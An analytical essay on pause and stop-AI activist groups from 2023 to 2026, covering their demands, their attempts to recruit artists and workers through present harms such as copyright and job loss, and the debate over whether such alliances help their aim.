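# How pause and stop-AI activists took up jobs, art and present harms, 2023 to 2026

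## Who are the pause and stop-AI groups, and what did they first ask for?

PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are grassroots organisations that want governments to halt development of more powerful general AI. They formed in the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their founders' greatest shared fear was that a machine more capable than people could escape human control and kill everyone. Between 2023 and 2026, the groups also began to talk about jobs, copyright, creative work and child safety.

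These groups use a few terms in nearly everything they publish. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Existential risk is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are the damage people attribute to AI already in use, such as lost work, unlicensed copying, deepfakes and harm to children.

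### PauseAI

The idea of a pause reached a wide public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures. Its list of dangers included propaganda and the extreme automation of jobs as well as loss of control, so work was a concern from the start, though not the central one.

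Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months later and took its name from the letter. PauseAI's *About Us* says he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risk. In *Safety First*, a WIRED profile, Meaker (2023) described him at 31, crying every other day and feeling that each goodbye to his parents or friends could be the last.

The first protest took place on 23 May 2023 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, counted five members, one of whom carried a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable." PauseAI (2023) first asked governments, and the EU in particular, to organise a summit on the risks of AI and to pause AI development "until we are sufficiently prepared". The volunteers wanted a summit because they believed that companies in a race would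 not stop unless governments made them, and that governments had to act together because no country would want to go first.

Their press release was almost entirely about extinction and did not mention job loss, art or children. It opened with the claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and compared this to boarding an aeroplane whose engineers gave it the same odds of crashing. Figures like this come from surveys of researchers' guesses, and nobody has measured the risk itself.

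By October 2024 the demand was a good deal more technical. PauseAI (2024) asked governments to stop the training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can make such models safe and democratic institutions can control them. A system would count as more powerful if it met any of these conditions:

- it has more than 10¹² parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual sums a computer performs;
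- its developers or regulators can expect its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's.

All UN member states would sign a treaty to this effect. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments, and inspectors would look for secret ones by tracking chips and monitoring energy use. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would continue. When about a dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in May 2024, KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause in Risky 'Frontier' Tech* noted that PauseAI was not asking to pause more routine AI products.

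The 2024 proposal does mention one present harm, in a side list of measures that would "effectively slow down" AI. PauseAI wanted to ban training AI on copyrighted material, saying this would help with copyright issues, slow growing inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Copyright was useful to the group's main goal, but the group was not yet campaigning on it for its own sake.

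PauseAI remains small for an organisation with global ambitions. In September 2025 it reported over 600 members, chapters in 13 countries and new money from the Future of Life Institute, which Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, identified as its largest single funder. Around June 2026 da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, reported total spending of under $600,000 since 2023, national groups in more than fifteen countries and some 200 people a month applying to volunteer. They were appealing for funds, so they had reason to stress both growth and thrift. They also warned that the money would last only until October 2026. Maxime Fournes is now chief executive, and Meindertsma sits on the board. National chapters choose most of their own activities within a charter the federation adopted in 2026.

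Its methods are lawful and fairly conventional: marches, leafleting, emails to representatives and briefings for politicians. Da Rui and Fournes describe the protests as a way to show politicians how many people support the cause and how serious they are. They say a member of the European Parliament agreed with them but told them she could not act without public support. A group that thinks it lacks voters' support has an obvious motive to seek it beyond the people who already fear extinction.

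### PauseAI US

PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI and has its own leadership, though people often confuse the two because their names are similar. According to PauseAI, the US group was registered in California on 24 January 2024. Holly Elmore, its founder and executive director, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank.

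Elmore began alone. In her first fundraiser, *Organizing to pause the development of AI*, she planned letter-writing parties, reminders to call senators, articles and online groups, with demonstrations once there were enough people. In *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*, she later recalled that a grant from Lightspeed and individual gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 had let her leave her job. She added that the organisation had no big funders. By her account, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI-safety work, would not support it "for political reasons".

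PauseAI US's demand is "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." It wants to achieve this through an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. But it also tells donors that it can do good without winning the treaty, because most of its effect will probably come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible. It reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails. These figures don't show how many separate people took part or what concerns brought them in.

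### Stop AI and Stop the AI Race

Stop AI grew out of a quarrel over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. They launched Stop AI in 2024, and a Stop AI press release (2025) also lists Derek Allen as a co-founder. Kirchner disappeared in late 2025 after an alleged assault on Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders, during an internal dispute, and he was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and has always kept to nonviolence. It now has five co-leaders.

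Stop AI is tiny. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* cites a count by The Register of four full-time members in Oakland and about 15 part-time volunteers, and quotes the group as saying it is poor. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its approach to that of Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, British climate groups known for disruptive protest. In October 2024 Stop AI planned a sit-in to block the entrance gate of OpenAI's office. Within the group's first year, an organiser explained in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that a small group could cause trouble for the company and draw public attention, but that actually stopping AI would take a coalition of "many concerned communities acting together".

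Stop AI's written demand goes much further than PauseAI's. In a proposal that dates from late 2024 at the earliest, the group wants governments to shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, and permanently ban their development. Governments would immediately get rid of any neural network whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, then lower the limit to 10¹² FLOPs, which the group likens to the power of IBM's Watson computer. This comparison is muddled, because the training limit is a total number of operations, while a computer's power is a number of operations per second. Read as a total, the lower limit is ten trillion times stricter than the first, and a modern laptop would exceed it within seconds. It would outlaw many harmless narrow systems that the group says it wants to keep.

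Stop AI plans to win by bringing 3.5 percent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on movements that overthrew governments. In the United States, that is about 12 million people. No one knows whether the threshold applies to banning a technology, but a group of around twenty can only reach it through mass recruitment.

Stop the AI Race came later. Goldman uses the name for a March 2026 protest in San Francisco that Stop AI took part in. This is some evidence that campaigners in the city could protest together without merging their organisations.

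### A pause with conditions and a permanent ban

PauseAI would allow training to resume if researchers can show how to build a more powerful system safely and if a democratic process controls it. Stop AI sets no conditions for resuming, because it holds that no experiment could ever prove that an AGI will stay safe forever. It also wants a new federal agency whose members must already believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

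In practice, the two groups' positions can be closer than they sound. In its 2024 proposal, PauseAI accepts that the alignment problem, getting an AI system to do what people intend, may be unsolvable, in which case it too would never permit the training. In September 2025 the group deleted the word "temporary" from its public statement because some readers took it as a prediction that the pause would be short. PauseAI said its position had not changed, which seems fair, since the statement kept the condition for ending the pause. The groups still differ on who must prove what and on what should happen to existing models. PauseAI's rule applies to new training runs, while Stop AI would destroy the models people use today.

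### Two camps in 2023

The pause groups came out of the AI-safety side of an already bitter argument with the AI-ethics camp. The AI-safety camp consists of campaigners and researchers concerned mainly with existential risk. Two of them, Barten and Meindertsma, wrote in TIME in 2023 that such risks were now widely recognised, citing the statement in which hundreds of industry and science leaders ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The AI-ethics camp is concerned mainly with present harms and corporate power. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, researchers known for an earlier critique of large language models, answered the Future of Life Institute's letter in March 2023 with a public statement. They argued that the harms of AI are real and present, that they are caused by the actions of the people and companies who deploy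 it, and that talk of powerful digital minds distracts from exploited workers and the mass taking of data. They wanted rules on transparency, accountability and labour practices. The camps disagreed partly about whether superhuman AI was coming and partly about which issue should get attention, since each suspected that the other's issue would crowd out its own.

### Widening the message

What the groups did next is an example of what sociologists call frame alignment, in which a movement's account of a problem, its "frame", comes to fit the concerns of the people it hopes to recruit. David Snow, Burke Rochford, Steven Worden and Robert Benford (1986) studied this process in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*. In frame extension, a movement widens its message to cover concerns that matter to possible recruits but were not part of its original purpose.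 Frame bridging takes less work, because the movement links up with people or groups who already hold compatible views but have no connection to it yet.

In September 2025, PauseAI held events around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on extinction from AI. This was bridging, because readers persuaded by the book needed little more than an invitation. But an illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators may never have thought about extinction, or may think the idea is nonsense. A campaigner has to show her that a pause on frontier AI would also help her trade.

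The label "frame extension" fits PauseAI better than Stop AI. PauseAI's first demand and press release were about catastrophe, so a campaign on employment fully qualifies as an extension. Stop AI's proposal lists mass job loss alongside extinction in its statement of purpose, and its demands include a ban on AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and a right for each profession to vote AI tools out. That proposal is not the group's founding text, though, and the group may have already widened its concerns before writing it.

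One question is whether workers, artists, parents, trade unions and members of the AI-ethics camp joined the pause campaigns, or whether the new messages mostly reached people who already agreed. Another is whether the campaigns' aims changed. Sociologists and activists worry about mission drift, a gradual change in what a movement demands or stands for, caused by new members, partners or messages. A group that adopts a slogan about jobs has drifted only if it replaces its demand for a halt to frontier AI, for example with a call for retraining schemes or licensing fees that would let developers keep training ever stronger systems.

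## What are the arguments for and against recruiting people through present harms?

Campaigners have proposed three ways of working with someone harmed by AI, such as an illustrator who has lost commissions to image generators. They can welcome her and hope she comes to share their larger fears about AI, ask her to support a pause for her own reasons, or fund her lawsuit so that it hinders the AI companies. Critics, most of them from within AI safety, have attacked all three approaches.

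### Hoping that people come round

The entry-point argument is that people who join over a present harm will later come to share the concern about existential risk. It has four premises. The first is that few people start out worried about extinction, and the second is that many already worry about work, deepfakes or their children. The third is that people who join a campaign over one of these worries will listen to its organisers for longer than strangers would. The fourth is that once they have heard the argument about extinction, they will believe it and act on it.

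The first two premises look sound. *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), published by the AI news publication Transformer, cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. It gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a builder is putting up a data centre behind the neighbourhood school, nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the daughter wants to leave college for construction work. John Sherman, a former television and video producer who now runs the AI Risk Network, would aim his campaigning at all of them. His own main fear is extinction, but he thinks "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

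The argument depends mostly on the last premise. Supporters compare these recruits to people who give up meat for environmental reasons and later accept the moral case against eating animals. Whether recruits make a similar shift may depend largely on their original grievance. A worker who expects AI to replace her already believes that the technology is powerful and that companies will use it without asking her. She doesn't have to change her views much to accept that the companies might lose control of it. An artist who thinks image generators plagiarize and produce rubbish would have to change hers more, because she would need to decide that the technology is far more capable than she now believes.

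Readers debated this in the comments on *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), a post that urges AI-safety campaigners to keep quiet about unrelated politics. Its author argued that most of the political left now regards AI as a scam, so an alliance would tie the safety camp to people who reject its main premise. One reader replied by citing two left-wing writers who had described AI wiping out humanity, but another thought the two writers were only making a rhetorical gesture. All of them were relying on impressions, but the disagreement matters because someone who thinks AI barely works would be hard to win over to the safety camp's view.

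The groups' own experience isn't very encouraging. One PauseAI organiser gave up the entry-point argument after finding artists hard to recruit. A director of PauseAI's Australian chapter estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. That suggests present harms do bring people in, at least in Australia, but it doesn't show whether any of them change their minds afterwards.

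Alex McCoy makes a more political case, which doesn't depend on converting anyone. He heads left-wing coalition work at Humans First, an advocacy group, and he told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless and that the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He argues that the safety camp will never match the industry's money and influence, so it has to ally itself with groups that have many supporters. Anton Leicht (2025), in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, predicted that such allies would end up in charge, because related but more popular ideas, such as general hostility to big companies, would take over any broad movement. In the 2026 article, he worries that AI safety will become an "omnicause" and that whatever law passes will then leave out extinction.

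The article replies that voters already rank extinction at the bottom of their concerns, so the issue may not get into negotiations at all without a coalition. That is a fair answer to anyone who would rather do nothing. But getting an issue into negotiations is much easier than keeping it in the final bill, and allies who never feared extinction have little reason to fight to keep the issue there.

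### One demand for many fears

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argues that people with different fears can all support a pause, even if some never come to worry about extinction. Someone who was highly sceptical about extinction, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, job loss and harm to the climate, asked how her group planned to appeal to people like them. She replied that PauseAI US is a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have".

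Elmore says the coalition already includes artists angry about copyright and lost work, members of the screen actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want control over digital copies of themselves, and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries. She also counts climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and people who don't want machines to take away human agency. Her own main fear is extinction, and she also thinks a pause is the only safe course for AI systems that might turn out to be sentient.

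Elmore argues that developers are building something powerful that they don't understand, and that it could go wrong in many ways, some of which nobody can predict. In her view, halting the development of more powerful models is one of the few measures that would help with nearly all of them. People who worry about different harms therefore aren't competing with each other, so she calls the feud between the AI-safety and AI-ethics camps silly.

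This argument requires less of the illustrator than the entry-point argument does, because she can go on thinking extinction is nonsense. Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that the group welcomes anyone concerned about AI who agrees with its proposed solutions. Elmore has contrasted this with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through quantitative reasoning and supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff. She says effective altruists would consider an artist's sense of being ripped off, or a plain wish not to have one's life transformed, the wrong reason to oppose AI.

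One argument against recruiting people through present harms is that a pause would not address all their fears about AI. When a supporter wrote that pausing AI "will help all anti-AI causes", a critic of PauseAI objected that limiting the very largest models would do almost nothing for people's other worries, while limiting something smaller, such as art generators, would do almost nothing about extinction and might make matters worse. PauseAI's 2024 proposal is the first kind of limit. It leaves existing models alone, so the generator to which the illustrator lost commissions would keep working, as would the tools people use to make deepfakes.

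The critic's first point is only partly right. Some harms grow with capability, and job loss is probably the clearest case, since a freeze today would protect everyone whose work current models can't do. It would also hold back whatever further power the leading companies expect to gain from stronger systems. A freeze offers no redress for harms that models already cause, though it might stop those harms getting worse. Elmore's argument therefore works well on people who fear future harms, but badly on those who want compensation for past ones. Stop AI's much harsher programme would satisfy more of the people who want compensation, but it is far harder to ask of a government.

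People who would all gain from a pause still need to recognise it as their common goal. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate campaigners stay united despite many quarrels because they share the goal of slowing and reversing global heating. Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns opposing a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such shared goal. Rogers thought they might agree on one if they met regularly. Elmore is in effect proposing that the goal be a pause.

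Leicht concedes that a single policy can unite people with little else in common. His example is the Leave campaign in Britain's referendum on EU membership, which brought together Eurosceptics of many kinds. He says AI safety has no policy as ambitious as leaving the EU, which is true of campaigns for transparency rules but not of the pause groups. His claim that specific demands go out of date is stronger. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a training limit of 10²⁵ FLOPs, would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025, and PauseAI had put both in its proposal. Changing course is hard for a popular movement, he adds, because members can take a new goal as a betrayal and have no visible measure of whether the old one is succeeding. They cannot see the risk of extinction going down, whereas road-safety campaigners could point to deaths to justify moving from seat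 belts to speed limits.

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a simple, precise demand makes a movement harder for outsiders to capture. The two views are partly compatible, since a demand to "pause" can still apply after a change in technology makes a particular number obsolete. But supporters who joined over copyright would then have to trust specialists to keep changing the number, and it isn't obvious why they would.

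People in the safety camp also doubt whether broad support would be deep enough. Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, reported in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (2026) that most of them favour big-tent protests in theory but have misgivings when they have to work with groups that don't stress existential risk. One person replied that only radical policies would be strong enough to help, such as barring private individuals from owning more than eight GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI, or negotiating a pause with China, and that governments would adopt them only if influential people understood why. On this view, the coalition can agree on a slogan and then split over enforcement, because someone who joined over plagiarism has never accepted the reason for controlling chips.

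### Paying for artists' lawsuits

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a campaigner in touch with artists, data workers, journalists and AI-ethics researchers, drafted a plan for a funder under which AI-safety money would help artists enforce existing law. The plan doesn't require agreement on a pause.

Ellen argued that companies training general-purpose models copy so much text and so many images from the web that they break laws on copyright, personal data and child sexual abuse material. Campaigners can enforce these laws now, instead of hoping for new ones in a year or two. Courts would restrict the data, which would make it harder for companies to scale up. Ellen also preferred courts to legislatures because companies can lobby to weaken a bill, whereas with a lawsuit "the most AI companies can do is try not to lose".

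At the time, creatives had filed six class actions in the United States. Ellen knew of none in the EU and thought the case was stronger there, because under a 2019 directive the exceptions for text and data mining must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Much would depend on how narrowly a court read those exceptions. If the project worked, it would become a template for suits over working conditions, unsafe products and pollution. Ellen's model was the Sierra Club, an American environmental group that sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find.

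The money was also meant to ease hostility between AI-ethics researchers and the safety camp. The ethics researchers had been helping artists but lacked funds, and they resented how much money moved through the safety camp while it ignored harms that were already happening. Ellen didn't expect the two sides ever to like each other, but thought unconditional funding might at least "take the intense edge off" and stop them hampering each other's work.

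Several readers objected that lawsuits over art don't aim to reduce existential risk. One defender of the plan compared the lawsuits to local opposition to a new coal plant. In the example, an environmental group wants to stop the plant, and finds that the developer lacks proper planning permission and that the locals are furious because the plant will spoil their view. The locals protest and sue, but they would be content if the developer moved the plant somewhere else, where it would emit the same amount of carbon. The defender argued that the group should still support them. Their campaign takes up the developer's money and time and damages its reputation, and another site is hard to find, so the developer may well abandon the project. People who would never have worked on climate change do most of the labour, and some may join the larger cause out of solidarity. The defender added that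 preserving the view has some value too.

The comparison is persuasive as long as it is hard to find another site for the plant, which for an AI company means another source of data. When a reader asked about research into training models on textbook-like material, Ellen accepted that a company could build a pretty good chatbot from licensed textbooks, but doubted that it could match ChatGPT's range. Another critic of alliances with copyright campaigners noted that big AI companies were already negotiating deals with large rights holders, and that Adobe and Disney were working on AI of their own. If enough rights holders sell, AI companies can switch to licensed data. Independent researchers who rely on open datasets would have a harder time, so the largest developers might even gain an advantage.

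A related objection is that these grievances could be settled without reducing the existential risk. If governments or companies paid artists royalties, or gave everyone who lost work a basic income at least equal to their former earnings, most of the people with a grievance might be satisfied, and developers could go on building more powerful systems. The critic who raised this objection considered an indefinite global pause the only remedy for both problems and wanted campaigners to put their effort into that.

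Ellen replied that a basic income was unrealistic, because AI companies lobby, avoid tax and compete for profit. She added that artists want companies to ask before using their work, not just pay for it. The critic answered that governments could impose a basic income if enough people lost their jobs and voted for it. Some voters would reject the bargain anyway. A reader of Transformer argued that permanent dependence on a basic income, with no way to get ahead by one's own work, horrifies the populist right. The demand for consent does rule out a flat payment after the fact. But a company can ask for consent and pay for it, and a model trained entirely on willing artists' pictures could still be as powerful as the developer can make it.

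Another practical objection was that losing a case can set a bad precedent. Ellen agreed, and saw this as a reason to prepare the European case carefully. An American suit over Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had contained technical mistakes such as calling its outputs "mosaics". Appeals might also continue until after the systems that campaigners fear have arrived. Ellen thought a treaty would take even longer, since negotiators took from 1946 to 1968 to reach one on nuclear non-proliferation. That comparison is a little unfair to treaties, because lawyers can run many suits at once but none of those suits would cap frontier training. One reader feared that nuisance lawsuits would turn sympathetic people inside the AI companies against the safety camp. Ellen replied that years of friendly relations had only helped those companies grow, and the reader conceded that the old approach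 had relied too much on inside influence.

One sympathetic reader, who had grown pessimistic about the feud, doubted that a peace offering from one side would achieve much. Money would answer the complaint that the safety camp ignores present harms, but not the complaint that talk of superhuman machines is a distraction.

Leicht opposes a broad movement, but his proposal is close to Ellen's. He prefers separate organisations that each speak for a narrow constituency, for instance on labour or on artists and copyright. His example is Encode, which pairs a youth-advocacy brand with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. But he doesn't want such groups to look like AI-safety projects. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and Leicht believes they did so because they thought the public opposition was genuine. If the next such protest could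 be traced to AI-safety funding, the industry could dismiss it as manufactured. This is a problem for Ellen's plan, because funding can only serve as a peace offering if the other side knows where it came from.

### Would artists' rules slow the right thing?

Ellen's case assumes that most restrictions on AI companies are useful. Matthew Barnett had already disputed this in December 2022, in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*. Artists had just held a mass protest against AI images on ArtStation, a site where they show their work, and some wanted to hire a lobbyist for tighter copyright law. Barnett called them neo-luddites, after the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Some of his friends in AI safety disagreed with the artists about art but wanted to join them to slow AI down.

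Barnett objected that AI progress has no single speed that governments can reduce. It comes from computing power, data and better algorithms, and if a law blocks one, developers will push ahead with the others. The choice of what to block also shapes the kind of AI that results, and some kinds may be easier to control. Suppose Congress lets companies train only on very permissively licensed material, such as works in the public domain. A chatbot might then resemble someone from more than 95 years ago, because the writing from that time is out of copyright. More seriously, researchers might lose access to data that would have helped with alignment. Quintin Pope, who agreed with Barnett, pointed out that language models pick up human values largely by imitating what people write, so a smaller pool of writers would give them a poorer and less fair sample of those values.

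Barnett also thought that once a government has built its regulation around copyright, it may find it very hard to switch to better rules. If it later lifts the restriction, progress that had been building up could arrive all at once.

Barnett made two large exceptions. He thought campaigners who expect very powerful AI in less than five years could reasonably help friendly groups pass poor regulations, which he called "desperate, but sensible". Many pause activists do expect AI that soon, so they can accept his whole argument and still make the alliance. He also had little objection to saying "I agree with delaying AI, but not for that reason", which is close to what Elmore's coalition does. His argument applies much more strongly to Ellen, who would fund the artists' own legal aims, and in the discussion he said he would not endorse funding the artists' lobbying group. He also thought such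 alliances might be a bit dishonest. One defender of PauseAI thinks organisers can avoid this by telling artists openly that they care mostly about extinction, and thinks most people would be fine with that.

In a reply to *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, Lauro Langosco argued that the clear first effect of any strong restriction is to slow AI down, while the effects on alignment are speculative and probably weaker. He added that in a good alliance, both sides would push only for what they have in common. Another reader said Barnett had misdescribed the artists, who mostly wanted companies to ask permission or pay, as developers of music generators already had to do under stricter copyright practice. A third doubted that artists' rules would affect the data alignment researchers need, such as human ratings of a model's answers. The same reader noted that stronger copyright might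 create a market for well-curated datasets, so the artists' victory could give developers better data. Someone else warned that stronger copyright would hold back responsible Western projects while less careful ones elsewhere carried on.

Vanessa Kosoy gave the most precise reply, comparing three amounts of computing power and data. The smallest would be enough to build transformative AI with the right algorithms and no attempt at safety. Aligned AI would need somewhat more. Building transformative AI by brute force, with something like today's methods, would probably need the most, and she expected the result to be unaligned. On these assumptions, the best legal limit is between the second amount and the third, because it blocks brute force but leaves room for aligned AI. The worst limit is between the first and the second, because it allows only unsafe AI. A limit below all three would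 delay transformative AI, but a government that relaxed it gradually would pass through this worst range before it allowed aligned AI.

Nobody knows any of the three quantities. Kosoy called the conclusion uncertain, although she thought most restrictions on data and computing power might well do more good than harm. Her model applies to a pause treaty as much as to copyright. The people drafting a treaty could choose the limit with this danger in mind, whereas artists negotiating licences have no reason to consider it.

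### Five demands compared

The arguments so far mostly concern artists. The table extends them to other kinds of people that pause groups might try to recruit. Its judgements are untested analysis.

**Analysis: what five demands would do for their supporters and to frontier AI**

| Demand | Whom it would satisfy | Would it slow frontier AI? | What would have to be true for it to do so |
|---|---|---|---|
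| Licensed training data | Artists, writers and publishers, especially owners of large catalogues; not artists who want no generators at all | Perhaps a little | Developers can't buy or create enough other data, the rule covers text as well as pictures, and rivals abroad obey it |
| Income support for displaced workers | People who mainly need the money; not those who value the work itself | No, and it could weaken resistance to AI | Governments fund it with a tax heavy enough to shrink companies' training budgets |
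| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Parents and child-safety campaigners | Hardly | Every general model must pass before release, and failure costs enough to delay the next training run |
| A halt to data-centre building | Neighbours worried about land, power and water; climate campaigners; some people who fear extinction | Yes, if it covers a wide enough area | Companies can't build elsewhere, and neither existing chips nor better algorithms make up the shortfall |
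| A treaty cap on frontier training | People who fear extinction; workers whose jobs stronger models would threaten; not people harmed by existing models | Yes, by design | Every country with enough chips joins and accepts inspection, and regulators adjust the cap as training methods change |

A halt to data-centre building is the closest parallel here to the coal plant. Neighbours would do most of the campaigning for their own reasons, and a campaigner who fears extinction would get a delay. But if a town wins, the builder may just move to the next county. A company short of new data centres could also shift some of its existing chips from serving customers to training. The allies may also disagree about the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people with a bad understanding of the situation would overwhelm such an alliance,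 and said the two sides have trouble agreeing on subjects such as data centres' water use.

The demands that would satisfy people soonest are also the ones companies could most easily accept. A government could largely satisfy artists with licensing, laid-off workers with income support and parents with child-safety rules, while leaving every developer free to train a stronger model. PauseAI US tries to guard against this by asking supporters to agree on the pause itself, whatever their original concern, but a legislature could still offer them other measures instead.

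## Did appeals on copyright win over artists?

Appeals on copyright mostly did not win over artists, although the evidence is thin. PauseAI ran a few media campaigns on copyright and got its material into a Facebook group with about 80,000 members. An organiser who took part remembers no response. PauseAI US reports that its coalition includes artists, but doesn't say how many. Tens of thousands of people, most of them creative workers, signed separate campaigns that asked for permission and payment rather than a halt to AI development.

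### What PauseAI tried

Copyright takes up very little room in PauseAI's records of its own work. The milestones that PauseAI lists for 2023 to 2025 are nearly all protests at AI companies or around AI summits:

- November 2023, outside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park;
- February 2024, at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco;
- May 2024, in thirteen countries ahead of the Seoul summit;
- February 2025, around the French summit;
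- June 2025, outside Google DeepMind's office in London.

In January 2026, the index of PauseAI's website had about a hundred entries, including pages on AI's environmental impact and cybersecurity, but none with copyright or artists in the title. The more general pages may still cover the subject, since the group's 2024 proposal called for a ban on training AI with copyrighted material.

PauseAI mostly looked outside the arts for speakers and signatories. It held its first training event in June 2025, and the guests named in *One year of PauseAI UK* (Connor Leahy, Rob Miles, David Krueger and Kat Woods) all came from the AI-safety community. That August, PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by more than 60 British politicians. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, did give an interview to *Creatives with AI*, a podcast for creative people,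 and PauseAI includes it in its press coverage. Judging by the podcast's title, though, many of its listeners may already use AI and not want to stop it.

So the best evidence on the copyright campaigns is one person's memory of them.

### An organiser's change of mind

A PauseAI organiser described the attempt to win over artists in a comment on Nate Soares's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). The comment is probably from the summer of 2025, because the organiser calls the DeepMind protest recent. A newcomer to the discussion had suggested that campaigners start with problems people can already see, such as deepfakes and threats to jobs, and bring up extinction once they had some momentum. The organiser had once believed much the same, but changed position after about a year of "soul-searching" at PauseAI's international body.

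The original plan followed the entry-point argument, as the organiser expected more people to listen if the conversation didn't open with extinction. The organiser found a Facebook group named Artists Against Generative AI and persuaded its administrators to share PauseAI's material, but PauseAI "literally got zero uptake from that". Its media campaigns on copyright also drew little attention and left it with no victories to build on. The organiser was still not sure why.

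The organiser concluded that everything PauseAI does should put extinction "front-and-centre". The group could still protest about other issues, as long as it always linked them back to extinction. The organiser's example was the DeepMind protest, which was about the company breaking safety commitments from the Seoul summit. The organiser admitted that whether DeepMind keeps those commitments probably won't decide humanity's fate, but the signs, the speeches and a comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care. The organiser also thought that winning over artists would have taken the movement in the wrong direction.

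The organiser's account is good evidence that illustrators did not turn up in large numbers, because the organiser was admitting that a favoured plan had failed and had been close enough to the work to notice if they had. It is much weaker evidence about artists in general. The organiser doesn't describe the material, say how many people saw it, or explain how PauseAI would have recognised a new member who came from the Facebook group.

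Only some of a group's 80,000 members will see a given post. Suppose that 5 percent saw it, 1 percent of those followed a link, and 5 percent of those who followed it joined PauseAI. These rates are illustrative, and I have no data behind them. They would produce an average of two recruits per post, and about one post in seven would produce none by chance. Zero recruits from a single group could therefore mean that the message works slightly or that it doesn't work at all.

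The result also doesn't show whether a message about extinction would have done better. PauseAI would have had to try that message on similar groups of artists, and the organiser mentions no such attempt. The worry about direction is a separate argument that doesn't depend on how many people the post brought in.

Soares gives similar advice in his essay. He argues that people who fear superintelligence often talk instead about an issue they consider more palatable, that it often isn't, and that listeners notice when a speaker is holding something back. He adds that a secondary issue can make enemies of people who agree on the main one. Copyright could easily do this, since someone can fear superintelligence and still enjoy making pictures with an image generator. But much of Soares's evidence comes from talking to politicians and their staff in Washington, whose job includes hearing about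 unlikely-sounding dangers, so artists may react differently. One commenter thought the strong version of his advice, that campaigners should describe the issue as they see it to any audience, was obviously false.

At least one chapter follows something like the organiser's rule. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, the Australian director who estimated that half of recruits care much less about extinction says the chapter keeps extinction as its core message to politicians and journalists. When someone raises another subject, such as data centres, its members try to stick to the facts and return to that message. The director sees a real risk that PauseAI could turn into a general anti-AI group.

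### The artists who did join

Holly Elmore gives a more encouraging account of PauseAI US. She says her coalition already includes artists and SAG-AFTRA members, so the appeal has reached at least some creative workers.

Her report has the opposite weakness to the organiser's. She gives no numbers, and her report would be true with only two or three people of each kind. As the head of the organisation, she has good reason to stress how varied its supporters are. She doesn't say whether the artists came because of a message about copyright, through friends, or because they already feared something larger.

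The two accounts can both be right, because they describe separate organisations. PauseAI has since broken off relations with PauseAI US, partly because of a dispute over attacks on people's character, as the discussion of *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* shows. The presence of a few actors in an American group doesn't show that the international federation's posts worked, and Elmore's account of artists' involvement could be true despite one failed post. There is also some evidence of breadth within PauseAI, whose chief executive, Maxime Fournes, included art among the concerns of people at a London protest march, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*.

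Actors in SAG-AFTRA can join PauseAI US as individuals even when their union campaigns for something else. The union itself has endorsed a campaign for licensing.

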